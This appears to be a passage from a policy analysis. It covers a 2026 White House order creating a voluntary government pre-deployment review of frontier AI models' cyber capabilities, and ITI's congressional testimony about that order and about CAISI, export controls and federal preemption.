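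The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. Section 3, on frontier models (the most capable ones), gave them 60 days to design a voluntary review, which works as follows:

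- The National Security Agency (NSA) tests how good a model is at cyber operations, using classified benchmarks, and its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

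The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI, and described it as "voluntary in form". Developers may well feel some pressure to take part, especially if they want to sell to the government, which runs the review.

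### Flynn's testimony and the objections of 2023

Nine days later, Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), he called the order a "constructive, pro-innovation step" that met an immediate need for coordination on cybersecurity. He then asked Congress to go further by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and increasing its budget. CAISI is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute.

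This is much warmer than ITI's reaction to Biden's reporting requirement, and Trump had dealt with some of the earlier complaints. Lang had doubted that computing power indicates risk, and the new threshold depends instead on what a model can do. Lang had wanted a clear purpose for collecting information, and the new purpose, cyber defense, is fairly narrow. Lang had also asked how the government would protect companies' secrets. Trump called for confidentiality, security and nondisclosure rules but left officials to write them.

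The new arrangement only partly answers Lang's question about who would handle the information. The NSA's director designates the models, but developers would give access to "the Federal Government", and no specific agency is named. The arrangement also goes further than Biden's in one respect, since officials would get access to the model itself rather than reports and test results. Flynn did not raise either issue.

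The most likely reason for the change in tone is that a company can refuse. Other parts of Flynn's testimony show how much ITI cares about that choice. Flynn opposed the Chip Security Act, which would compel companies to track exported AI chips, but acknowledged that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location. Flynn also urged Congress not to write technical limits for export controls into law, because the technology would outgrow them. The same concern applies to a compute threshold.

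ITI's members had also changed their practices. Flynn described them as including "leading frontier AI labs", and pointed to programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that already gave selected organizations early access to models for cyber defense. An order that encouraged such sharing would have these companies expand a practice they had started voluntarily. Flynn worried about the legal risk of sharing. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information on cyber threats was due to lapse on September 30, and Flynn wanted Congress to renew it for the long term.

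The request on CAISI went beyond praise for Trump's policy. Trump had put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover and given NIST only a consulting role. ITI asked Congress to strengthen the civilian testers, whose work relies on technical standards rather than secret benchmarks. In 2023 it had also backed NIST's guidance on testing.

Flynn did not mention preempting state AI laws. ITI had not necessarily lost interest, since the Banking Committee oversees export controls and most of the testimony dealt with chips, trade and energy. In June ITI had praised a voluntary review of frontier AI models. On December 7, ITI (2026) proposed that the incoming Congress regulate them through a federal safety framework, which it presented as "a unified regulatory approach". It probably hoped that one set of federal rules would replace those of the states.
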